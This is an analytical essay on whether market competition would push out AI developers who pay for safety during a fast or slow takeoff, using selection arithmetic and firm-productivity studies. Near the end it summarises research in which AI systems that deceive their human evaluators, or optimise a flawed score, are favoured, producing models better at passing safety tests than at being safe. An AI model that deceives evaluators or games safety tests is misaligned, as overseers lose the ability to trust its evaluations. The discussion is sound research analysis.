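# Competitive selection and the speed of AI takeoff: whether safe developers have time to be outcompeted

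## The question and the terms it needs

Competitive selection is the process by which better-performing firms, products or methods spread and displace worse-performing ones. People who worry about the safety of artificial intelligence often cite it as a reason not to rely on some developers choosing to be careful. If being careful puts developers at a disadvantage, they will lose ground to less careful competitors. How much ground they lose depends on how long the competition lasts, so the worry is connected to a separate dispute about the speed of AI *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

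Suppose two AI developers differ only in how much effort they put into safety. They have the same number of chips, equally good researchers and the same customers. One devotes a tenth of its effort to safety. It tests models before release, studies how they fail, and holds back a model that behaves oddly under test. The other puts that tenth into making its next model better. When takeoff is over, will the careful developer still be in business, and will it still be careful?

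### The argument that competition removes the careful developer

The pessimistic answer rests on four premises:

1. The safety practice is costly.
2. The cost makes the developer less successful: its product is worse, dearer or later.
3. Less successful developers shrink, close or change their ways, while others copy the more successful ones.
4. This happens often enough for small differences to add up.

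If all four hold, the practice becomes rare and eventually disappears, whatever its merits.

A *safety tax* is whatever a developer gives up in money, time or performance to make its AI safer. Most writers call it an alignment tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike) divides it into lost performance, development expense and delay. An example of delay comes from Anthropic, whose head, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

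Some safety work puts a developer at no net disadvantage. Companies train raw language models to follow instructions and stay within bounds, and *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues that this constraint gives the models most of their economic value. Leike reports that human evaluators preferred an instruction-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. Competition spreads practices like this. The selection argument concerns safety work that does put a developer at a net disadvantage, such as months of testing that customers don't notice.

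A developer that moves a tenth of its effort away from capability research probably loses less than a tenth of its results. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a lab that puts half its computing power into capability research and crosses the takeoff period in 18 months. Cutting that share to a quarter delays the finish by about four months, partly because a slower lab owns more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. By the same formula, moving a tenth of the research compute elsewhere (from 50 to 45 percent of the total) delays the finish by about 0.6 months, or 18 days. Gan assumed diminishing returns to research compute rather than estimating them, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the handicap in dispute could be small.

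Even a small handicap may matter commercially, because customers who rent access to a model can easily switch suppliers. Leike expects them to leave a supplier whose models do worse at the tasks they care about. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* objects that this assumes an efficient market, and predicted instead that a few conservative giants would settle into a cosy oligopoly with plenty of slack. A few giants have emerged, but the cosiness is less evident. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) describes years of feuds and competition among the four biggest labs.

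That leaves repetition, which takes time. Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because being 10 percent more expensive could lose a company many customers "in the long run". A developer with a slightly worse product is outcompeted gradually, as contracts expire, buyers compare products, and investors see a few sets of accounts. A takeoff might not leave enough time for this to happen.

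*Selection* is any change in how common a practice is that happens because its users grow, shrink, disappear or attract imitators at different rates. A *round* is one cycle in which differences in performance change market shares, budgets or the choice of which practices to copy. If a round lasts three months, a one-year takeoff contains four rounds and a ten-year takeoff contains forty. If a round lasts a year, because budgets and large contracts run for a year, the numbers are one and ten.

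Selection can remove a safety practice in two ways. In *elimination*, firms that keep the practice shrink or leave the market. In *adaptation*, firms survive but drop the practice, because they copy their rivals or expect losses.

### How long a takeoff lasts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), classed takeoffs by calendar time. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The clock starts at human-level machine intelligence and stops at superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives the relation behind his forecast:

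rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to increase once AI reached human level, first because the field would attract more money and attention, and then because the AI itself would do most of the improving. He also expected recalcitrance to fall, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. The summary's author was unconvinced, and found the most controversial step to be the claim that a human-level system would soon become the main source of its own improvement.

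Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who earlier worked at OpenAI, proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and a more abrupt takeoff is fast. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of past world output and found two apparent cases of the abrupt kind. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, based on sparser records, was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. It found no later cases.

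The two definitions differ on what counts as slow. In an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete. Bostrom's scale would class this as a moderate takeoff, yet Christiano is the best-known defender of slow takeoff. He said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was closer to seeing a "good chance" that this transition would take a single month.

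Economic growth is an awkward measure of takeoff speed when the question is how long selection has to act. Christiano told Filan that believers in very fast takeoff imagine AI systems improving AI systems inside one laboratory and becoming far more advanced before they have much effect on the physical world. Such a takeoff would barely show in output statistics until its end. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, objects more generally to measuring takeoff by growth. Calendar time is simpler, so here "fast" means months or less and "slow" means many years.

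The argument depends on the number of rounds of competition, and calendar time is only a proxy for that. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* similarly proposes measuring a takeoff by how much useful alignment work people can do before it ends, since a few days might be enough if technology had sped that work up sufficiently. Markets could also speed up. A year could hold more rounds than a decade does now if AI systems did the purchasing and compared suppliers every night, but not if people still signed the contracts.

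The rounds may also be spread unevenly across the period. In Gan's model, the takeoff runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the capability gain takes about 15 of the 18 months, and the second half takes about three. Most of the commercial competition would therefore happen while both developers were still selling fairly modest systems.

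Forecasts do not settle how long the transition to superintelligence will take. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the full automation of coding within a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would follow within three. The length also depends partly on policy. The AI Futures Project has since proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One-year and ten-year transitions are both worth taking seriously, and the two rival hypotheses differ over them.

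### Two rival hypotheses

One view is that a fast transition protects careful developers, because it ends before customers and investors can punish them. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, reached this idea by considering a bleak far future in which a fiercely competitive economy of AI systems eliminates everything people value for its own sake, such as art and leisure, because it is unprofitable. He asked whether the same reasoning doomed any AI that keeps to ethical limits when its rivals do not. He answered that gradually outcompeting such systems "takes time", and that this process matters most where competition on cost and performance is intense and long.

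For the twins, this hypothesis predicts that the careful developer survives a one-year transition and is still testing at the end, though it may have somewhat fewer customers and a somewhat worse model. In a ten-year transition, the same small disadvantage compounds. The developer's revenue lags, so it buys fewer chips, and its next model falls further behind. By the end it has become marginal, closed, or given up testing to survive.

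The opposing view is that a fast takeoff makes a small early handicap decisive. Kokotajlo's essay also describes this case, in a scenario he calls FOOM. One AI system or family of systems improves and becomes cheap so quickly that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world). A rival project that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system costs half as much and can do twice as much. Scott Alexander gives a blunter version in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*: China is six months ahead of the United States one night and has fusion power, nanotechnology and starships the next morning. Alexander doubts that such a takeoff will happen while computing power is the limiting resource.

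Here the predictions reverse. A hundred-day delay takes up more than a quarter of a one-year transition but less than 3 percent of a ten-year one. In the one-year transition, the delay leaves the careful developer too far behind its twin to catch up, even if no customer has left it. In the ten-year transition, the same delay does little harm, because the careful developer can learn the leader's methods and catch up long before any lead becomes overwhelming.

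A fast takeoff contains fewer rounds of competition, and it may also raise the stakes of each round. Both hypotheses allow for both effects but differ on which is larger. On the first view, no single round can do much damage, so the outcome depends on how many rounds there are. On the second, one round near the end can matter more than all the earlier ones together, and a developer that is slightly behind when it begins has no later round in which to recover. Kokotajlo took both dangers seriously and suggested hoping for a contest in between, where arriving early matters moderately.

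### Dropping safety before any market verdict

Both hypotheses assume that the careful developer stays careful throughout. But its managers might expect to lose to the twin and cut the safety budget while the firm still has plenty of orders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, describes how companies match a rival's cuts to safety investment until all of them invest less than they would prefer, while their relative positions stay much the same. Market shares would not show this decline in safety. Someone looking for careful firms that competition had put out of business would find none, and could wrongly conclude that competition had done no harm.

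Adaptation of this kind doesn't require a completed round, so it could happen in a one-year transition, in a ten-year one, or before takeoff begins. The speed that developers expect drives it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) attributes the neglect of safety in the contest between the United States and China to an acute fear that the other side will finish first. If that is right, developers who believe small delays are fatal could abandon safety practices even where such delays are harmless.

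There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback on winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a fixed chance of stopping after each further round, so players didn't know when it would end.

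The researchers did not find the effects they had registered in advance. Players facing a 90 percent maximum risk played no more safely than those facing 60 percent, and a player's general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The opponent's last move did predict unsafe play. In the fullest regression, when the two players were level and a player had just chosen safe, the odds of that player switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also chose unsafe more often, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the regression. These findings are exploratory and come from a game between pairs of volunteers, whereas a company also has to consider its board, regulators and reputation. They do show that people can abandon caution in response to a rival during a race, before there is a final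 result.

Recent news about the companies is mixed. In July 2026 a third-party review found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Two months later, as Berkowitz reported, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development and put safety ahead of growth. Endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out. But if the labs did slow down together, and the safety tax were equal for every rival, it would not put the careful developer behind.

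## How many rounds it takes to displace a costly practice

When only some developers bear a safety tax, simple arithmetic gives the speed at which competition displaces them. Suppose a market contains careful developers, who test their models before release, and careless ones, who skip the tests. Let p be the careful developers' share of the market, and let s be the fraction by which testing reduces their growth factor in each round. If s is 10 percent and careless developers double their business in a round, careful developers multiply theirs by 1.8.

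Biologists use the replicator rule for this kind of problem. A type's new share is its old share, multiplied by its fitness (here, its growth factor) and divided by the average fitness of the whole population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from the same rule before extending it to AI systems that design their successors. With fitness 1 − s for careful developers and 1 for careless ones, the average is 1 − sp, and the shares after one round are:

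careful: p(1 − s) / (1 − sp)

careless: (1 − p) / (1 − sp)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the average. What remains is a rule about the odds, p/(1 − p), which are the careful developers' share relative to everyone else's:

new odds = (1 − s) × old odds

Each round multiplies the odds by 1 − s, so n rounds multiply them by (1 − s)ⁿ. For the careful share to fall from 50 percent to 10 percent, the odds must fall from 1 to 1/9, which takes ln 9 / −ln(1 − s) rounds. The table converts this number into calendar time for three round lengths.

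| Growth lost per round (s) | Rounds from 50% to 10% | If a round lasts a month | If a round lasts a quarter | If a round lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 72 | 6 years | 18 years | 72 years |
| 10% | about 21 | 1¾ years | 5¼ years | 21 years |
| 30% | about 6 | 6 months | 1½ years | 6 years |

In a one-year takeoff with quarterly rounds, careful developers who start with half the market finish with 47 percent of it if s is 3 percent, 40 percent if s is 10 percent, and 19 percent if s is 30 percent. After a ten-year takeoff, they have 23 percent, 1.5 percent and less than a millionth of the market, respectively. So if the handicap stays constant, a fast transition protects careful developers if they lose little each round, but a loss of 30 percent a round hurts them badly within a year.

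The s in this rule measures lost growth, so it can be smaller or larger than the safety tax, depending on how readily customers switch. The table uses the same s when rounds get shorter, which is often wrong. A developer that loses 10 percent to its rivals over a year loses about 2.6 percent per quarter, and counting in quarters doesn't make it shrink faster. Shorter rounds speed up displacement only if s per round stays the same, for example because customers now reconsider their supplier four times a year instead of once.

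The number of rounds also depends on the careless developers' initial market share. If they start with 1 percent, they need about 223 rounds to push the careful share down to 10 percent when s is 3 percent, and about 64 when s is 10 percent. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves that in populations whose members inherit fixed behaviour, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted type is rare at the start. This dependence disappears when individuals can learn and pass on what they learn. Firms can learn, so a count based only on firms growing and shrinking may be too high.

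### Price's equation

A formula from evolutionary biology, Price's equation, handles growth and learning together. In its simplest form, the change in the average value of a characteristic equals the covariance between that characteristic and relative fitness. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and it is negative if one tends to be low where the other is high. The simple form assumes that characteristics pass on unchanged. Harris derives the full version, which in compact notation is:

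Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the characteristic, z̄ is its average, w is fitness divided by average fitness, and Δz is the change in the characteristic between a parent and its offspring, or between a firm in one round and the same firm in the next. E is the average over the population.

Let z be 1 for a developer that tests its models and 0 for one that doesn't. With developers weighted by size, the mean z̄ is the share of the market that tests. If that share is 50 percent and s is 10 percent, the covariance term, which measures elimination, is −2.6 percentage points, matching the odds rule. The second term measures adaptation. If a tenth of the remaining careful developers also give up testing in each round, this term subtracts another 4.7 points in the first round, more than elimination does. The share then falls from 50 to 10 percent in about 9 rounds, compared with 21 by elimination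 alone.

If every developer tests to the same standard, z does not vary and the covariance is zero. But because selection depends on relative fitness, it also does not favor a trait that benefits everyone equally. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, gives the example of an imaginary "Frodo gene" that saves its entire species from extinction. The gene does not become more common, because individuals without it benefit just as much. Similarly, a developer whose safety work prevents an industry-wide disaster also saves its rivals, but still has to pay for that work.

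Where customers value safety, s can be negative and competition spreads the careful practice. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation in *The Selfish Machine?*. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Passengers can see that a plane has crashed, but customers of an AI company may have no comparable way to tell that it has skipped a test.

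### Yudkowsky's case that corporations hardly evolve

Yudkowsky was answering a claim by Perry Metzger that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. He thought the claim was too vague to be useful, because it left out how much pressure there would be. For evolution to build up complex features, he argued, all of these conditions have to hold:

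1. The competitors make copies of themselves.
2. They differ substantially in their characteristics.
3. They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
4. The same characteristics keep going together with reproductive success.
5. Descendants inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations.
6. New individuals frequently replace a large part of the population.
7. All of this continues through many repetitions.

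Corporations compete, and some of them die, but they pass on their traits poorly. Much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, and a spun-off subsidiary does not get a copy of the chief executive. Yudkowsky argued that if a company's great-great-grandchildren barely resemble it, selection cannot accumulate over more than about four generations. DNA, by comparison, is copied with roughly one error per hundred million letters. He estimated that even if corporations copied themselves that accurately, they would have evolved for at most ten generations so far.

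Yudkowsky did not deny that bankruptcy weeds out incompetent firms, but he called this kind of filtering a "once-off winnowing". He compared it to the night sky, where short-lived stars disappear and long-lived ones remain, but new stars do not inherit their longevity. In his view, human designers supply nearly all of the complexity in a company, and selection by bankruptcy adds very little.

To show how much repetition evolution needs, he cited a gene that gives its carriers 3 percent more children and takes 768 generations to spread. The calculation is in his earlier essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, which gives the formula:

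generations to spread = 2 ln(N) / s

where N is the size of the population, in this case 100,000. Although 768 looks very different from the 72 rounds in the table, both numbers come from essentially the same rule. The gene starts as a single copy, so its odds begin at about 1 to 100,000 and have to reach about 100,000 to 1. The careful developers' odds only have to fall from 1 to 1/9. A costly practice that half the market has already abandoned therefore needs about a tenth as many rounds as the gene.

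The earlier essay also explains why markets can be faster than genes. A business that earns 20 percent on its capital attracts more investors, and other people set up similar businesses. A gene gets no such help, so Yudkowsky compares it to a Henry Ford who has to sell one car to buy the parts for 1.01 more, and repeat this until he has a million cars.

### When a single step is enough

In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Nick Bostrom objected that the conditions might be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but that selection can have important results without creating any. He imagined a population of tiny self-copying robots with a separate circuit that stops them from copying after a certain point. If a mutation disables the circuit in one robot, its descendants multiply without limit, so one step of selection produces a catastrophe. He also gave an example from the economist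 Robin Hanson, in which space colonists who burn up shared resources are very rare at first but eventually dominate the frontier of settlement.

Dropping a safety practice looks much more like the broken circuit than the evolution of an eye. Developers who do little testing can exist from the start, so they don't have to emerge through a series of small improvements, and a few managers can end a testing programme in an afternoon. The practice only has to last long enough within each firm for the market to reward or punish the firms that have it, rather than pass accurately through hundreds of corporate generations. If changes of leadership kept switching firms between careful and careless, even this condition would fail, and growth would stop favouring either kind consistently.

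But Bostrom's robots differ enormously in fitness. Normal robots stop copying altogether while the mutants continue, so the mutants take over after relatively few doublings. A developer that skips a few weeks of testing gains a much smaller advantage. At s = 3 percent, one step of selection reduces careful developers' share from 50 percent to 49.2 percent. The objection shows that selection doesn't require complexity or accurate long-term inheritance, but a practice with a small handicap still takes many rounds to displace through growth alone.

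Copying between firms could shorten the process. Another commenter, George Weinberg, pointed out that companies can copy a successful idea without anything like biological reproduction. A reader who signed as John replied that few American manufacturers had taken up statistical quality control, even though W. Edwards Deming and others promoted it to them from the 1930s to the mid-1980s. Weinberg then softened his claim from "likely" to "conceivably" and said it was an interesting question why firms copied good ideas so seldom.

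Quality control is demanding for managers and workers to learn, while giving up a safety test requires no new skill. The slow spread of Deming's methods may therefore be weak evidence of how quickly developers would imitate a rival that stopped testing. The main obstacles to imitation would be promises to customers, staff who object, and any laws that require the test. Developers may also find it hard to tell that a rival has stopped testing, although its earlier release date is public.

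Boudry and Friederich see copying as a reason to be wary of the evolutionary analogy. When companies borrow freely from each other, lines of descent become tangled, and natural selection "loses traction" as an explanation. That may be right as a point about biology, but it offers the careful developer little protection, because copying also makes adaptation quicker.

### Fast clocks and slow clocks

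Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety is much less reassured than Yudkowsky by the slowness of evolution. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that what matters is "not absolute time, but the number of generations that pass". Natural selection often needs hundreds or thousands of years to change a biological population visibly, but he writes that several generations of AI systems might fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. In April 2026, researchers from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research and two other institutions warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge.

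Hendrycks also sets weaker conditions than Yudkowsky does. He uses three formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The resemblance can be loose, so a model trained from scratch still qualifies if its makers reuse an earlier design or dataset. Lewontin's conditions are enough for some selection to occur, while Yudkowsky wanted to know when selection would be strong enough to build complex things. Loose resemblance meets Lewontin's requirement, but it also makes the second term of Price's equation large, and changes between versions can then undo what selection achieved.

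Hendrycks is right that the arithmetic doesn't specify a timescale. But thousands of generations of AI models can pass within one round of competition between the firms that make them. His own example of web browsers shows how the two timescales differ. Developers patch browsers every week and make larger changes from year to year. Yet he describes the evolution of browsers as taking decades, and Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer only in 2022. Microsoft itself survived and adapted as a firm, moving to a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

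The gap between the two timescales can now be much wider. Lo and Zhao describe how OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work simultaneously on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate results and built on the promising ones, and reached a solution in about 88 hours. All this variation and selection took about 1 percent of the length of a one-year contract for AI services.

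The traits that fast selection favours depend on the test used at each step. In Harris's model, humans decide how much computing power to give each AI system's descendants. If a system gets more computing power than its real abilities merit by deceiving the human evaluators, selection favours both ability and deception. Lo and Zhao reach a related result for agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the ones that score best. If the score measures the wrong thing, producing more variants moves the agents towards the wrong behaviour faster. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but this may be slow.

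These results suggest that within a short takeoff, many rounds of automated development could produce models that are better at passing safety tests than at being safe. Market shares would not reveal this danger, because the careful developer would still exist and still run safety tests, but those tests would catch less.

Developers revisit the decision to keep testing at intermediate intervals, because managers can run the full set of tests or cut some of them for each new model. A developer that releases a model every two months makes this decision six times in a one-year takeoff, even if its largest customers choose a supplier only once in that time. A new competitor also needs time to raise capital and obtain chips. So the shorter rounds in the table better indicate how quickly developers adapt, and the longer ones how quickly they are eliminated. Researchers can measure how quickly less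 productive firms in ordinary industries lose ground.

### Chance among a handful of developers

The odds rule describes averages, which are reliable only in large populations. Even in biology, luck matters a lot when a type is rare. *Evolutions Are Stupid* says a new beneficial gene has a probability of about 2s of spreading, where s is the gene's advantage. A gene with a 3 percent advantage therefore has about a 6 percent chance, and it usually dies out before its advantage can make a difference.

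Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so luck averages out less than it would across many firms. Suppose one careful and one careless developer start level, carefulness slows growth by 3 percentage points per quarter, and luck typically moves each developer's quarterly growth by 10 percentage points, independently of the other's. The careful developer then has about a one in three chance of being ahead after a year, and about a 9 percent chance after ten years. With fifty equally sized developers of each kind, most of the luck would cancel out, and the careful group's chance of being ahead after a year would be about one in a thousand.

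Lasting differences between firms can also hide the effect of a small handicap. One developer may have better researchers, cheaper chips or a richer parent company, and any of these could far outweigh the cost of testing. If the careful developer happens to have the best researchers, the covariance between testing and growth is positive, and rivals trying to learn why it succeeded may even copy its tests. Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats a selection process as less Darwinian when success depends less on an individual's characteristics and more on accident. By that standard, competition among four or five AI companies over a year or two is only weakly Darwinian.

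Even so, when there are only a few developers, a safety practice can disappear suddenly and for reasons unrelated to its cost. If only one of four developers does the safety testing, a lawsuit or a failed product that puts it out of business will end the practice in that market.

Chance also affects the penalty for carelessness. Suppose a careless developer gains 3 percent per quarter on its careful rival, but has a 5 percent chance each quarter of an accident that halves its business. Lo and Zhao measure long-run success by the average logarithm of growth, and by that measure the careful developer does slightly better. Over a one-year transition, however, the careless developer has an 81 percent chance of avoiding any accident and finishing ahead. Its chance of avoiding any accident over ten years is only 13 percent. A transition short enough that careful developers lose little business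 by testing could therefore also end before careless ones have an accident.

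## How fast ordinary markets eliminate costly practices

The odds rule converts a handicap into a number of rounds, but we first have to measure the handicap. The closest evidence comes from ordinary industries, where economists have studied for decades how quickly less productive firms lose market share. They study this because much of economic theory assumes that the process works well.

### Friedman's argument and its critics

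Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit. Critics objected that real managers lack the information and tools to do this. Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) were among those who replied that competition would favour firms that acted like profit-maximisers, however their managers made decisions. They argued that these firms would prosper and expand, while others would lose capital and eventually close. Economists could then predict the survivors' behaviour as if each firm had calculated how to maximise profit. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces the history of this idea and calls it the market selection hypothesis.

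If the hypothesis is right, a safety practice that lowers profit can't last, whatever the managers think of it. According to Friedman, a firm that keeps failing to maximise profit can survive "only by the addition of resources from the outside".

The argument that selection leads to profit maximisation gives no timescale, and some economists also doubt its conclusion. Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should model selection itself, because it leads to profit maximisation only in certain circumstances. Dutta and Radner (1999) found that firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting indefinitely. Intuitively, money paid to shareholders can't cover losses in a bad year. If new firms are varied enough, nearly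 all the firms that survive for a very long time will not have maximised profit.

Andrew Lo, the economist who proposed the "adaptive markets" hypothesis, said in an interview with Nautilus that selection also needs a long time and a stable environment to make markets efficient. Lo was talking about investors, but this matters for AI developers too, because their products and customers change so quickly that testing could lose a developer business one year and win it business the next.

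Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, and the gaps last a long time. Yet most theoretical models still assume that only the best firms survive, according to *Theories of market selection* (Fontanelli, 2023).

### How much business moves to better firms

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, studied 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees between 2000 and 2007: 15,371 French, 10,428 British, 7,296 German and 3,049 listed on US stock exchanges. They measured productivity as value added per worker, which is sales minus all non-labour costs, divided by the number of employees. In the average British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the mean was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it.

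An industry becomes more productive if its firms improve, or if the better firms take a larger share of it. The researchers separated these effects with a formula:

change in industry productivity = Σ (average share × change in productivity) + Σ (change in share × average productivity)

The sums run over all firms, and the averages are over two consecutive years. Suppose two firms each have half of an industry, with productivities of 100 and 80. A year later, the more productive firm has 52 percent of the industry, and the weaker firm has raised its productivity to 84. Industry productivity has risen from 90 to 92.32. The weaker firm's improvement contributes 1.96 of the 2.32 increase, and the shift in shares contributes 0.36, or about 16 percent. The formula makes nearly the same split as Price's equation, in which the covariance term corresponds to the shift in shares.

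In the real data, the shift was smaller still. It accounted for 10 percent of productivity growth in the median French industry, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and −1 percent in Germany. Changes inside firms accounted for the rest. The negative figure means that jobs moved slightly towards less productive firms, possibly because of restructuring and reforms in Germany during those years. Selection was no stronger in the two more market-oriented economies, though the researchers had thought it might be.

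They also found no kind of industry in which selection was reliably strong. In computers and electronics, shifting shares accounted for 51 percent of productivity growth in Britain and around 30 percent in France and the United States, but −3 percent in Germany. In textiles, the figure was 57 percent in France and negative in the other three countries.

These shares count jobs, but firms compete mainly for sales, so Dosi and colleagues also tested how well productivity predicts sales growth. An earlier study of French and Italian manufacturers, by Bottazzi and colleagues (2010), found that a firm's productivity in a given year explained only about 3 to 5 percent of the variance in growth rates. When Dosi and colleagues added the previous year's productivity and each firm's average, the explained share rose to 19 percent in France, 18 percent in Germany, 15 percent in the United States and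 14 percent in Britain. Unidentified, lasting differences between firms explained more of the variance than productivity did.

The share of variance in growth that productivity explains does not show how fast selection works, because if luck made growth rates vary enormously, productivity could explain little of the variance and still decide which firms win in the long run. A rough conversion to speed is possible for France, which both studies covered. In the newer study, the standard deviation among French firms was about 20 percentage points for growth rates and about 0.5 for the logarithm of productivity. If productivity explains 5 percent of the variance in growth, then a firm that is 10 percent less productive than its competitors grows about 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly. By the odds rule, firms with that handicap would take about 230 years to fall from half the market to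 a tenth. This estimate combines numbers from two different samples, so only the order of magnitude means much, but even if the true time were a tenth as long, or about 23 years, selection would still be slow compared with a ten-year takeoff.

The newer study also found that growth depended almost entirely on changes in productivity and hardly at all on its level, which the odds rule doesn't allow for. In the typical industry, 1 percent higher productivity this year was associated with about 0.2 percentage points more sales growth, but 1 percent higher productivity last year was associated with about 0.2 points less. A firm that became 10 percent more productive could therefore expect about two points of extra growth that year. If it then merely stayed 10 percent ahead, it could expect no extra growth, because the two effects would cancel out.

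Similarly, a careful AI developer would lose some business when it started testing and then grow about as fast as everyone else. The odds rule assumes that the same handicap reduces growth by the same fraction in every round. If AI companies resembled these manufacturers, a constant safety tax would do much less damage over ten years than the rule predicts. A tax that rose every year would still cause a new loss of business each time.

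Selection may be stronger than these numbers indicate, for two reasons. The first is that official industry categories are too broad. Dosi and colleagues point out that a Fiat 500 doesn't compete with an Audi A4, and neither competes with a Ferrari. Even if Ferrari has much higher productivity than Fiat, we shouldn't expect it to take Fiat's customers. Productivity may matter much more among close rivals, and comparing all carmakers would hide this.

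The other reason is that most studies measure productivity by revenue, so a firm can look productive either because it is efficient or because it charges high prices. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's quantities and prices separately. Physically efficient producers tended to charge less, which made them look less productive when measured by revenue. Earlier work had therefore failed to separate the opposing effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and had understated both. The manufacturing study has the same weakness, since it adjusted sales for each industry's general price level and not for each firm's own prices.

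Selection acts on profit, because a firm needs profit to survive, and efficiency is only one source of it. Suppose testing makes an AI developer's service 10 percent more expensive to provide. If customers will pay 15 percent more for a service they trust, the developer is more profitable than its rivals despite being less efficient. If they won't pay anything extra, the whole cost comes out of its margin.

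### Which firms close

The manufacturing study measured selection only among firms that stayed in the data, because the data did not show whether a firm that disappeared had closed or had just stopped reporting. This method would show almost no selection in a market where weak firms hardly shrink before suddenly going bankrupt.

*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) looked at closures directly, using a representative survey that followed independent American businesses for eight years from their start in 2004. Less productive firms were more likely to close, as the theory predicts, but productivity explained only a modest part of the variation in which firms closed. Profitability had no significant effect on survival, which is surprising on Friedman's view, since losses are supposed to drive firms out.

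So a market can have many closures and still select only weakly for efficiency. About half of new firms close within five years, according to earlier research that Dosi and colleagues cite, but many of these closures have little to do with efficiency. If half of all AI start-ups closed in the next few years, that alone wouldn't show that competition was removing the careful ones.

Elimination can be slow even in financial markets, where it should be fastest because people can trade in seconds and a wrong forecast costs money directly. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, modelled an economy in which some investors are right about the average rate of growth and others are wrong. If all of them have the same preferences, the mistaken investors lose out in the long run, but with realistic numbers the process is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor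 who is persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate the market, because survival in the model also depends on patience and attitude to risk. For example, an investor who saves more can make up for worse bets.

This kind of slowness arises because small differences take a long time to add up, as with the odds rule. It doesn't come from contracts or from customers who don't bother to switch.

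### How competition changes the firms that stay

Productivity is usually higher in more competitive markets, which needs explaining if competition doesn't remove weak firms very effectively. Competition could make each plant more productive, for example by leaving managers less room for slack, or it could raise the average by closing unproductive plants. Backus (2020), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, set out to separate these two explanations using the American ready-mix concrete industry, which has many local markets with different amounts of competition because wet concrete can't be transported far.

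Backus tested these explanations in three ways. First, he checked whether more of the demand moved to productive plants in competitive markets. Second, he modelled the decision to close a plant and used the model to correct for plants missing because they had closed. Third, he examined the shape of the productivity distribution. If competition works by closing weak plants, it should thin out the bottom of the distribution much more than it raises the top. He did not find more selection or reallocation in more competitive markets with any of the three tests. Instead, individual plants in those markets were more productive, perhaps because they specialised or had better management.

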